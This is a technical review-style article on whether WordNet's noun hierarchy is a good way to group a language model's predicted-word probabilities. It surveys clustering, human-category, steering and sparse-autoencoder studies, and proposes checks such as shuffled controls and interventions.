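Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one type of name and applied it to another. The map often still identified the right parents, but steering success dropped sharply. They conclude that the directions that affect predictions are largely specific to each type of hierarchy. A result for places may therefore not hold for WordNet's animals, foods or tools.

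### What this means for category totals

The evidence from unembedding vectors gives some reason to prefer WordNet's broad noun categories to arbitrary ones. The vectors of words in the same broad category share a component, so a change in the text that makes some animal words more likely will often make others more likely. The evidence is weaker for narrow categories, ambiguous words and words of several tokens, which the studies mostly left out.

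A rise in the total for "animal" still doesn't show that the model's predictions shifted towards that category. If a text begins to describe a farm, "horse", "barn" and "hay" may all become more likely. A table of WordNet categories would then show increases for animals, artefacts and plant material, although the farm topic caused all three. The geometry reflects a general similarity between related words, which is compatible with a shift towards either a category or a topic.

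The strongest evidence that models use hierarchies comes from Sakata and colleagues' steering experiments, but their prompts asked for the category. Saying what a panther is requires the word "mammal" or something close to it, while a model can predict what a farmer feeds just from which words tend to follow. Showing that the model uses "animal" to predict what a farmer feeds requires an intervention on that prediction at a layer before the last, because at the last layer the change in each word's score follows directly from the vectors.

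## Where do taxonomic groups and the model's own groups come apart?

Most of the studies of unembedding vectors began with WordNet's categories and tested whether the words in each category resemble one another in a model. Researchers can also form the model's own groups, using only its vectors or behaviour, and then compare them with WordNet's categories.

### Clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues ran 250,000 sentences from news articles through a 12-layer version of BERT and collected the model's internal vector for each occurrence of each word at each layer. Different uses of the same word can therefore end up in different clusters. Their clustering method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. To keep the number of vectors near 200,000, they dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words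 that occurred more than ten times.

The program starts with each word occurrence in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread of the vectors within clusters, stopping when 1,000 clusters are left. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and found 243 (87 per cent) meaningful. They also judged whether a cluster still made sense when combined with its closest relative, as American and British rock bands would, and found that it did in 142 of 187 cases.

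The 87 per cent figure may be too high, because people easily see a theme in a list of words. In *Disambiguating Noun Groupings with Respect to WordNet Senses*, Resnik gives the example of a cluster containing "attorney", "counsel", "trial", "court" and "judge". Readers take it to be about law without noticing that "counsel" can also mean advice and "court" can refer to royalty. The BERT annotators judged only real clusters, so we don't know how many random groups they would have accepted.

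Dalvi and colleagues then compared the clusters with existing sets of labels. They counted a match if 90 per cent of the occurrences in a cluster had the same label. A cluster could match several sets.

| Set of labels | Matches among 1,000 clusters in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Upper and lower case | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
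| Shared letter sequences | 20 |
| LIWC, a set of psychological word lists | 15 |

Fewer than 4 per cent of the clusters matched WordNet. Many clusters consist of names, which WordNet mostly lacks, and others consist of numbers or adjectives. The limit of ten occurrences also removed the most common nouns, which WordNet covers best. Being narrower than a WordNet category would not by itself have prevented a match, because the labels shown in the paper, such as food and person, are supersenses, so even a cluster of only dog breeds would have counted.

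The match with WordNet was high at the embedding layer, before the model has taken the surrounding text into account, and fell steadily after the middle layers. Clusters from the lower layers grouped words for family relations, for example, or for directions in space. The match with parts of speech and other grammatical labels was better in the higher layers. The high match with WordNet at the embedding layer fits the evidence from unembedding vectors, which, like embeddings, are the same in every text. Once vectors reflect each word's role in its sentence, those for words with similar meanings may no longer be close together.

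Some of the clusters that matched no label combined existing labels, as in a cluster of singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Others had a clear theme that no label covered, such as compound words. The rest made no sense to the researchers.

Many clusters grouped words by how people use them. BERT separated decimal numbers that were percentages from those that were amounts of money. It sorted animals into land, sea and flying animals. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". WordNet has "aunt" under "relative" and "maid" under "servant", and their closest shared hypernym is "person".

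### Later work on models' own groups

Later studies also clustered a model's vectors but changed the method or the kind of model. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) followed the BERT procedure and found several clusters for different facets of the word "trump". *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used k-means, a faster method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It compared labels written by people and by language models for 500 clusters, and found that the models' labels were often more consistent and more expressive. A consistent label can still be wrong, since a model can also impose a theme on a list.

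In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the speed of k-means with the more coherent groups of the older method. Their program learns a fixed set of typical vectors and represents each of a model's internal vectors by one of them. In tests on 12 combinations of model and dataset, it needed about as much computation as k-means. It improved faithfulness, meaning how well the groups account for the model's behaviour, most clearly on models that predict the next token. These models may match WordNet better or worse than BERT did, so BERT's 4 per cent shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

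In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) studied the vectors a model assigns to tokens at the start of processing. They linked each token to its *k* nearest neighbours and used a program to find groups of tokens with many links among themselves. A larger *k* gives coarser groups. For the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3, the program found 7 groups with *k* = 100, 844 with *k* = 50 and 32,535 with *k* = 6.

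The coarsest groups separated names, adverbs, word pieces and number symbols. At the next level, Albert, a small relative of BERT, separated names of people and places by country, with an average precision of 0.81. Numbers formed groups for years, sums of money, percentages, fractions and times. The finest groups depended more on the form of the words. The models also had groups for animals, plants and colours, as WordNet does. But unlike in WordNet, moving from coarse to fine groups in these models doesn't mean moving from general to specific kinds of thing.

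Another way to find a model's own groups is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that a hierarchy of such features should satisfy. For example, whenever the feature for "tennis racket" is active, the one for "tennis" should be too, and the two should tend to get stronger together.

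In their tests on images, a problem called absorption often broke these rules. In its hard form, the specific feature is active and the general one is not. In its soft form, the general feature gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. If text models behave the same way, a researcher can't assume that a feature for "animal" will respond to every animal. The hierarchy also differs from WordNet's, because Grandien and colleagues count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, while WordNet classifies a racket as a piece of equipment, on a path that doesn't include "tennis".

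### Categories that people use

WordNet's categories can also differ from those of ordinary speakers. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of three psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 everyday categories, such as furniture and birds. The researchers clustered each model's vectors for the items with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories.

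They measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groups. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT Large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size. Word vectors that predate today's language models did about as well. A broad match with human categories therefore seems to need little more than statistics about which words occur in similar texts.

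The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and Shani and colleagues tested whether more typical members had vectors closer to the vector for the category's name. For input vectors, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 in BERT but below 0.15 in most models that predict the next token. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's ratings less closely than the input vectors did.

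Typicality can still affect what models predict. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that models are more confident when naming the category of a typical member than of an atypical one, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. Vector similarity may be a poor measure of the effect.

Shani and colleagues also found that the models' clusters were more compact than human categories, on a score that combines the information in the grouping with the spread of the vectors inside each group. They conclude that models are biased towards statistical compression, while human categories serve other purposes. Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because k-means is designed to find clusters with little spread, which was not the aim of the people who produced the human categories in the 1970s.

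The human categories also differ from WordNet's. One of the experiments included "bat" as an untypical bird, while WordNet puts bats under "mammal". BERT's division into land, sea and flying animals may be closer to everyday thinking than to zoology. WordNet classes "shark" as a fish, "whale" as a mammal and "crab" as a crustacean, so no heading below "animal" covers all three of these sea animals. A total for "insect" also leaves out "spider", which many people would call a bug.

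### Patterns that disappear from the table

WordNet's editors knew that their hierarchy separates words that belong to one situation, and they called this the tennis problem. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) quotes the WordNet editor Christiane Fellbaum's example, in which nothing links "racquet", "ball" and "net" to the idea of a court game. "Racquet" falls under "sports implement", while "ball" and "net" fall under "game equipment". The lowest hypernym all three share is "instrumentality", which also covers cars, chairs and saucepans. An umpire is a person and a match is an event, so adding those words leaves the set with no shared hypernym below "entity".

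A thesaurus arranged by subject handles this better. Roget's Thesaurus puts "rackets", "ball game" and "netball" in one paragraph. George Miller, who led the WordNet project, promised a correction in version 2.0. Later versions do link some words to topics, but a program that follows only hypernyms ignores those links. In *Adding Dense, Weighted Connections to WordNet*, Boyd-Graber, Fellbaum and colleagues (2005) instead chose 1,000 synsets and asked people how strongly one brings another to mind.

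A model's predictions can be related in ways that WordNet's categories don't capture. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022) reports that XLNet, a model from 2019, suggested "electricity", "internet", "car" and "water", among other words, to replace "phone" in a sentence about bad weather that ends "and there was no phone". A person can easily see that these are all things people miss when a storm cuts them off, but WordNet classes electricity as a phenomenon, a car as an artefact and water as a liquid. A table of total probability by hypernym would therefore show a little probability under each category and no pattern.

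The next table shows how much can be lost, using two invented predictions for the word after "At the tennis club, everyone was watching the" and "At the sailing club, everyone was watching the". Each predicted word is in its correct sense.

| Category | Tennis club | Sailing club | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| event | match 0.30 | race 0.30 | 0.30 |
| artefact | ball 0.16, net 0.04 | boat 0.16, sail 0.04 | 0.20 |
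| person | umpire 0.10 | captain 0.10 | 0.10 |
| unplaced | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two texts have identical category totals, although they share no placed words. The entropy of the placed words and the effective number of words in each category are also the same, so these checks would not reveal the difference. A heading for tennis would total 0.60 in the first text and 0 in the second.

More specific headings would separate game equipment from boats, but "match" and "race" are both directly under "contest", so half of the placed probability would still look the same. Only the words themselves show that one text is about tennis and the other about sailing.

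Totals can hide a social bias in the same way. Suppose a model predicts "maid", "nanny" and "aunt" after one description of a person, and "butler", "gardener" and "uncle" after another. If the two sets have the same total probability, the total for "person" will be the same. More specific headings such as "servant" and "relative" would also mix the two sets, because they sort people by work and family, not gender. The cluster of female roles in BERT suggests that a model can distinguish roles by gender.

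### Headings that suggest the wrong category

A heading's total can also be high for a reason the heading doesn't describe. After "The exterminator got rid of the", a model might predict "rats", "cockroaches", "ants" and "pigeons". The most specific WordNet heading that covers all four is "animal". Its total would be correct but would suggest animals in general, when the four words all name things people want to get rid of. If the model also predicted "mould", the heading would exclude it because mould is a fungus, even though it fits the same pattern.

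WordNet's synset for "pest" won't help here, because it is listed as a kind of animal, and rats and cockroaches are elsewhere, under "rodent" and "insect". WordNet uses the same link for a role an animal has in relation to people, such as being a pest, as it does for what the animal is, such as a rat. A total for "pet" would likewise leave out the most popular pets, since the path from "dog" doesn't pass through "pet".

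Roles also make the groups of words for people misleading. In Princeton WordNet, "teacher" and "doctor" come under "professional", which comes under "adult". "Mother" comes under "relative", by way of "parent" and "ancestor", and "farmer" comes under "person", by way of "creator", so neither counts as an adult. Suppose a text's setting changes from a hospital to a farm and the model's probability moves from "doctor" to "farmer". The total for "adult" falls, and a reader might wrongly think that words for children have become more probable.

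Grammar and spelling can produce similar effects. The word after "In the tree she saw an" has to begin with a vowel sound, so "owl" and "eagle" are more likely there than after "In the tree she saw a", and "squirrel", "cat" and "monkey" are much less likely. The total for "bird" may rise and that for "mammal" fall, though the texts differ by only one letter. Dalvi and colleagues found clusters based on spelling, capital letters and position in the sentence, so researchers should consider such explanations before looking for one in the meaning.

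### Shifts inside a heading

Some changes in a model's predictions stay within one category and don't change its total. Words with the same basic meaning can differ in register, the style of language that suits an occasion. WordNet puts "child", "kid", "minor" and "tyke" in a single synset. A model may predict "minor" in a court report and "kid" in a chat between friends, but even the most specific category total would not distinguish these predictions.

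Grouping by hypernym can also hide sentiment. After "She opened the letter with", a model might put 0.40 on "joy", "delight" and "pride" if the earlier text is hopeful, and the same amount on "fear", "anger" and "grief" if it is threatening. All six words are under "feeling", so they add 0.40 to that group in either case. Separating cheerful predictions from gloomy ones requires different categories. More specific hypernyms wouldn't reliably provide them, because WordNet's editors didn't arrange feelings mainly by whether they are pleasant.

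WordNet classes "20" as a large integer in every text, but BERT separates percentages from prices. A program that keeps numbers would therefore not show a change from a percentage to a price. A category total also gives every member the same weight, so a total of 0.30 for "bird" could come from robins in one text and penguins in the next, even though people (and, to some extent, models) treat the two quite differently.

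### Specialist vocabulary

WordNet mainly covers everyday English, so its categories fit technical text badly. *TaxoLLaMA* (Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues, 2024) compared WordNet with two taxonomies of research topics, one for computer science and one for psychology. Only 5 per cent of the terms were in WordNet, which also contained just 2 per cent of the links between terms in computer science and 4 per cent in psychology. For 92 per cent of the pairs examined, WordNet had no path from one term to the other, although the paper doesn't make clear whether this includes pairs whose terms WordNet lacks. Some of the remaining pairs linked a term to itself.

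Knowing WordNet also evidently helps a model little with the computer science and psychology taxonomies. On a version of mean reciprocal rank, the WordNet-trained model TaxoLLaMA scored 7.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second without further training. After training on the two taxonomies, it scored 24.9 and 29.8, compared with 48.0 for WordNet nouns. An older system designed for the task reached about 58 on both, so the two taxonomies can be learned.

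Some of the mismatch comes from the research-field taxonomies rather than from WordNet. The psychology taxonomy lists "olfactory toxicity in fish" as a kind of neuroscience, though it is at most a topic that a neuroscientist might study. Taxonomies of research fields tend to group terms by subject, as Roget's does, so a strict is-a hierarchy will disagree with them even when it contains all their terms. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to choose between the listed hypernyms and TaxoLLaMA's answers, it mostly chose neither.

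Technical terms made of everyday words can also end up under the wrong heading. After "We trained a random", a model trained on machine learning text will put most of its probability on "forest", because a random forest is a common statistical method. WordNet puts "forest" under "vegetation". A table of totals for a statistics paper could then suggest that the model is predicting plants.

### Where taxonomic groups should work

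However, many of the words that could fill the same place in a sentence are close together in WordNet. In *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020) used several models to suggest replacements for a given word, and looked up how each suggestion was related to the original. For nouns, most suggestions were either synonyms or co-hyponyms (words that share a hypernym). Kokosinskii and Arefyev give the example of "onion" and "garlic", which have the same direct hypernym, and "onion" and "apple", whose shared hypernym is further up the hierarchy.

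Chang and Bergen add that models which fill in hidden words are more likely to predict such neighbours than a word's own hypernym. In place of "robin", they are more likely to predict "sparrow" than "bird". Category totals work best in this case, because the probability is spread over many specific words and the general term can stand for all of them, even though it rarely appears among the predictions.

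The result probably overstates how closely next-token predictions follow WordNet's relations, for two reasons. First, when a word had several senses, the researchers used the pair of senses closest in WordNet, which makes words seem more closely related. Second, most of the models were given the word they were replacing, which a model predicting the next token is not. Two older models that weren't given the word, context2vec and ELMo, made far more suggestions with no known relation to it.

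The examples in *Always Keep your Target in Mind* show the difference. One sentence says that fighting is not a natural state "for that dog or that bull to be in". In place of "bull", XLNet suggested "cat", "horse", "wolf", "lion", "pig", "bear" and "cow", plus three words for people. ELMo, without access to "bull", gave ten suggestions that included "horse", "dog", "beast" and "creature", but also "situation" and "thing". Current models use the text before a word much more effectively, so they would probably do better than ELMo here.

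Even people often chose substitutes that had no direct relation to the original word in WordNet, so such words aren't simply errors when a model predicts them. Kokosinskii and Arefyev found that words that tend to occur with an ambiguous word but couldn't replace it still help a program work out its meaning. A table of totals spreads these words across unrelated headings or counts them as unplaced.

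Taxonomic groups should therefore work best when the preceding text already limits the next word to one kind of thing. The limit can come from a verb ("The farmer fed the", "For breakfast he ate some"), a list ("The zoo has lions, tigers and") or a phrase that announces a category ("tools such as"). Here the next word is likely to be a common noun, and the alternatives are likely to be co-hyponyms. The headings should be broad, such as "animal", "food" and "tool", because the evidence for narrow categories is weaker.

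The method is much less suitable when the text sets a scene but leaves open what kind of thing comes next. "There was no", "They talked about the" and "Everyone was watching the" can each continue with an object, a person or an event, so the likely words more often share a topic than a category. The method also suits nouns better than other words. When people suggested substitutes for adjectives and adverbs, WordNet lacked 18 and 25 per cent of the words in the right part of speech, compared with less than 7 per cent for nouns and verbs. When the likely continuations are names, numbers or technical terms, most of the probability may not fall under any meaningful heading.

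## How can a grouping be checked, and what can replace it?

A table of category totals doesn't show whether its headings suit the prediction, so a researcher has to test them separately. Four checks are useful, ranging from varying the researcher's own choices, the weakest, to changing the model's internal state, the strongest. If a grouping fails, the researcher can instead form groups using text statistics, the model's vectors or another model's judgement, but these groups need checking too.

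### Changing the cut and the sense rule

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable cuts and sense rules and report only the findings that hold in every version. In the farmer example, animal words get more than half the probability under all four rules for counting "chicken" (between 0.540 and 0.720). But food gets more than people under two of the rules and less under the other two, so a claim that the model favours food over people would depend on the rule.

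This check is a proposal based on results such as Clark and Weir's, where a single link in WordNet changed how general many headings were. It can't detect an error that all the cuts share, such as the poor separation of the tennis and sailing clubs.

### A shuffled control

A shuffled control measures how often arbitrary categories of the same size would give a result as large as WordNet's. Suppose a researcher tracks eight words, and a change in the text raises the total probability of the animal words by 20 percentage points. The table gives two invented examples of how this could happen. In both, tokens outside the table lose the 20 points.

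| Word | Animal? | Change if the gain is widespread | Change if one word dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | +6 | +20 |
| cat | yes | +5 | 0 |
| horse | yes | +5 | +1 |
| goat | yes | +4 | −1 |
| baby | no | −1 | −1 |
| guest | no | +1 | +1 |
| fire | no | −2 | −2 |
| family | no | +2 | +2 |
| Total for animals | | +20 | +20 |

The control applies the label "animal" to each of the 70 possible sets of four words. When the gain is widespread, only the real set of animals gains 20 points, so the result has a probability of 1/70, or 1.4 per cent, under random labels. When "dog" dominates, 21 of the 70 sets (30 per cent) gain at least 20 points, because most sets that include "dog" do about as well as the real one. The total rises equally in both columns, but when one word dominates, the rise is no reason to prefer the heading "animal" to an arbitrary one.

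With thousands of words, a researcher would draw perhaps a thousand random assignments instead of listing every possible one. Each draw should keep "dog" and "dogs" in the same group, since any sensible grouping would. It also helps to swap only words of similar frequency, because common words tend to have larger changes.

Published studies, including Park and colleagues', use such controls on models' vectors, so applying one to category totals is a small step. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, show why the control must preserve category sizes. They studied families of nouns from WordNet in Pythia-160m, a small open model, using a sparse autoencoder to split its vectors into features. Their preregistered measure was the share of a family's examples that had the same most active feature. They expected this share to correlate with a theoretical threshold at −0.6 or lower, but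 the correlation was +0.41.

Family size explained most of this correlation. Even if every word in a family has a different top feature, the share is one divided by the number of words, which is 0.25 for four words and 0.10 for ten. The threshold also falls as families grow, so the share and the threshold fell together for a reason unrelated to meaning. Adjusting for family size reduced the correlation to 0.14.

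The researchers then developed a new measure on 50 families and applied it unchanged to new families. It compares how closely the autoencoder's features match a family's shared direction with how closely they match its members' own directions. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and none of 500 random regroupings produced a correlation as strong. This is good evidence that real families differ from random ones, although the random groups didn't match the real ones in word frequency or depth in WordNet.

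Passing the control means only that a category does better than chance. A harder test would compare WordNet's categories with topics from a thesaurus, using groups of the same sizes.

### Do the members move together?

If "animal" is a good heading, changes in the text should tend to raise or lower its members' probabilities together. A researcher can test this by running many prompts and correlating the words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Probabilities are less suitable because they must add up to one, so a large rise for "dog" tends to lower the other animals' probabilities.

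The unembedding formula shows what such a test measures. The score of word *v* is u<sub>v</sub> · h, so over a set of prompts the covariance of two words' scores is

cov(v, w) = u<sub>v</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ<sub>h</sub> u<sub>w</sub>

where Σ<sub>h</sub> is the covariance matrix of the model's final vector over those prompts. The unembedding vectors are fixed, but Σ<sub>h</sub> depends on the prompts. A set of prompts that differ only in their setting can make "horse" and "barn" move together, and another set can separate them.

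The prompts should therefore vary the kind of thing and the topic independently. Four prompts are enough to start, pairing "The farmer" and "The zookeeper" with each of "fed the" and "painted the". If changing "painted" to "fed" makes "horse" and "lion" more likely and "barn" and "cage" less likely, the words under "animal" respond alike to the verb. If changing "farmer" to "zookeeper" makes "lion" and "cage" more likely and "horse" and "barn" less likely, topic matters too. Both effects will probably appear, and the total for "animal" would describe only the verb's effect well.

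This design is also a proposal. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used the same logic to separate the effects of meaning, wording, language and script on a model's internal features.

### Does an intervention move the category?

The strongest check changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on the category. The steering experiments by Sakata and colleagues did this for prompts that asked for a category. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary word prediction. The researchers averaged the vectors of a category's members and added the result to the model's state while it generated words. In Gemma-9B, the probability of switching to the target category reached 0.68 with this averaged vector and 0.45 with a vector taken from a label for the category.

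A direction averaged over all the animals might simply promote those particular words. A better test would estimate the direction from half of the animals, add it at a middle layer after "The farmer painted the", and measure the probabilities of the other half. The other half should become more likely, without large changes in their probabilities relative to one another, and "barn" should not. A random vector of the same length should have no such effect.

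Zhang and colleagues included several of these controls. Adding a family's direction at layer 6 raised the parent category's score relative to alternatives by a median of 0.052, which increases the odds by about 5 per cent. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.047, and a random direction had almost no effect. But the direction for a member of the family also raised the score by 0.052, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "fruit" from that of "apple".

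Removing the family's direction lowered the score by only 0.009. Adding a direction shows that it can influence a prediction. A researcher who wants to claim that the model uses "animal" after "The farmer fed the" needs to remove the "animal" direction to see how far the model depends on it.

### Does the model predict a group by one process?

A category could pass these tests even if the model predicted its members in several different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to compare processes without first describing them. The paper tests whether GPT-2 predicts certain groups of tokens by a process like the one it uses to identify parts of speech.

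A measure called congruity compares two models, or one model on two tasks. To compute it, a program makes variants for each model and task by changing parts that don't affect the model's behaviour on that task, so each variant should still use the same process as its original. The program then measures how well a linear map can turn one set of internal vectors into another. If two models use the same process, the first model's vectors should be about as close to the second's as to those of its own variants.

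Each round makes one comparison from each side and adds one to a count *s* whenever a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. After *n* rounds,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Suppose ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the variant is closer in 10 of them, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, so the vectors don't distinguish the two models. Congruity is 0.5 if the variant is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

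They first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The four algorithms that began by sorting the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that counted. The measure therefore separates different processes even when they give the same answers.

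For parts of speech, the researchers gave GPT-2 examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb" and had it label a new word. They found the parts of the network that mattered by shuffling the labels and restoring one part's output at a time. They then took 100 sentences from web text and compared the model's states when it predicted different groups of tokens.

| Tokens predicted | Congruity with part-of-speech identification |
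|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles; prepositions | No different from all tokens |
| Other punctuation; opening brackets and quotation marks | Slightly higher |
| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Clearly higher |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Clearly higher |

Sun and Toneva expected the last two groups to stand out, because ending a sentence requires recognising its grammatical structure. The results fit this, but closing brackets are a less convincing case because, as they note, a very simple network can predict a closing bracket from the opening one without identifying any parts of speech. High congruity may therefore reflect some broader similarity between the tasks.

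The study had no groups based on meaning, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 predicts animal words by one process. It does suggest an experiment, with naming a word's category ("oak:plant, trout:") as the comparison task and animals, foods and random nouns of similar frequency as the groups. If animals scored no higher than the random nouns, there would be little reason to think the model predicts animal words by identifying a category.

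### Groups from word counts

Brown clustering, published by Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM in 1992, groups words automatically. Each word starts in its own class, and the program repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least information about which class follows which. The mergers form a tree that a researcher can cut at any height, but each word has only one place in it, even if its meaning varies between texts.

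Lee (1997), in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, describes a method developed with Fernando Pereira and Naftali Tishby that lets a word belong to several clusters. It represents a noun by the verbs that take it as their object. The distance between a noun *n* and a cluster *c* is

D(n, c) = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v | n) ln [p(v | n) / p(v | c)]

and the noun's share in the cluster is

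p(c | n) = exp(−β D(n, c)) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(−β D(n, k))

The number β controls how sharply the method separates the clusters. β starts low, with all nouns in one cluster, and the clusters split as it rises. If β is 2 and "chicken" is at a distance of 0.5 from a cluster of animals and 1.5 from a cluster of foods, its shares are 88 per cent animal and 12 per cent food. The shares add up to one, so they could replace the sense shares in the formula for category totals.

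Lee clustered words from 44 million words of news reports and 10 million words of an encyclopedia, and the clusters helped to predict which verbs and nouns go together. But they have two weaknesses for grouping a model's predictions. A word's shares in the clusters don't depend on the sentence it appears in, and the clusters describe a collection of texts rather than the model.

### Groups from the model's vectors

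Clustering the unembedding vectors produces groups derived from the model itself. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) did this with k-means on the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000.

| Number of clusters | Name given to one cluster | Some of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | subword stems | analys, synth, correl, walked |
| 50 | three-digit numbers | 199, 128, 125 |
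| 1,000 | economic terminology | capitalism, shortages, recession |
| 5,000 | supernatural entities | ghost, devil, wizard |
| 5,000 | bees | bee, bees, Honey, hone |

Some of these clusters are close to WordNet categories, but the bee cluster mixes an insect with a food. It also includes "hone", presumably because the token can begin "honey". The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, just as a user of WordNet has to choose a cut.

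*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a way to group words at several levels of detail. The method finds the main directions in which the word vectors differ, then groups words that have the same pattern of positive and negative values along them. One direction gives two groups, two give up to four, and three give up to eight. In a dataset of simple stories, contexts ending in phrases such as "want to" matched a group of infinitive verbs, and contexts with "was so" matched descriptive adjectives. These groups reflect which words can come next, which suits a next-token distribution, but they may sort words by grammar when the reader wants them sorted by meaning.

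Clusters of middle-layer vectors, like those in BERT, can separate the uses of one word, but making them takes more computation because the researcher has to run the model on many texts. A predicted word also has no middle-layer vector of its own until the researcher adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A clustering method usually puts each vector in one group, but a model's state may combine several properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the model's vector *x* into a long list of mostly zero activations z<sub>j</sub>, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from the directions d<sub>j</sub> of the active features:

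x ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sub>j</sub> d<sub>j</sub>

A common version is trained to minimise

‖x − Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sub>j</sub> d<sub>j</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |z<sub>j</sub>|

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, and the λ term penalises feature activity, so the network learns to represent each vector with few features. Other versions fix the number of active features instead.

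At the last layer, the score of word *v* is also roughly a sum of contributions from features, Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sub>j</sub> (u<sub>v</sub> · d<sub>j</sub>), leaving aside a constant and the model's final rescaling. A feature that raises the scores of "dog", "horse" and "cat" together would be a candidate for "animal". Features can't supply category totals, because they contribute to scores rather than probabilities and several can contribute to one word, but they may help explain why a total changed.

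Researchers disagree about how much the features reveal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the most frequent features and missed the rest. If the same holds for text, autoencoders are least likely to find features for rare categories.

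They also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These scored 0.87 for how well a label predicted a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and did about as well in tests of editing facts. However, the constraint still left room for learning, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, the minimum required, can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. With fixed random directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, although training does contribute something.

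### Do autoencoders recover hierarchies?

The penalty on activity works against hierarchies, because it charges for "animal" and "dog" separately. Zhang and colleagues worked out a simple case. Suppose *k* members of a family are active, and each is a shared parent direction plus its own part of length α, at right angles to the others. Using one feature per member gives no error and costs λk. Using only the parent feature costs λ but leaves an error of α<sup>2</sup>k. The parent alone is cheaper when

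λ ≥ α<sup>2</sup>k / (k − 1)

With three active members and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the distinctions between members disappear, and below it, the method describes the members without a parent feature. In autoencoders trained on artificial data, the switch happened near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the autoencoder kept both kinds of feature.

Tests against known categories give mixed results. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared an autoencoder's features with concepts that included hand-written word lists. Lists such as weekdays and months had their own features, but for 60 per cent of list–group pairs, these lay outside the larger group's part of the feature hierarchy (the part for "time", for example). This was true of only 13 per cent of random subsets of the same kind of group,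 so a meaningful subcategory is apparently more likely than a random one to be separated from its parent. Starting from the features gave a better result, since 70 per cent of the pairs with a specific upper feature were hypernym pairs.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that over 95 per cent of the links between features were predictive rather than taxonomic, meaning that one feature helps to predict when another is active without including it. But the test for a taxonomic link was strict, requiring at least half of one feature's eight strongest examples to be among the other's eight strongest. Even in a perfect hierarchy, only one or two of the strongest examples for "animal" might be dogs, so the test would miss the link to "dog".

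Some researchers build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) place groups of specific features below general ones, for example "corgi" and "greyhound" below "dog". Grandien and colleagues later tested this design on image data alongside five other types. Its parent and child features were active together, but the children were rarely more specific than their parents. Most of the other hierarchies had only two levels. The one deeper type produced a sensible group for birds, although it included angels, and put swimming pools and billiards under "pool". These results may not carry over to text, but they show that a tree-shaped design doesn't guarantee is-a relations.

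### Labels written by another model

Clusters and features come without names, so a language model usually reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score.

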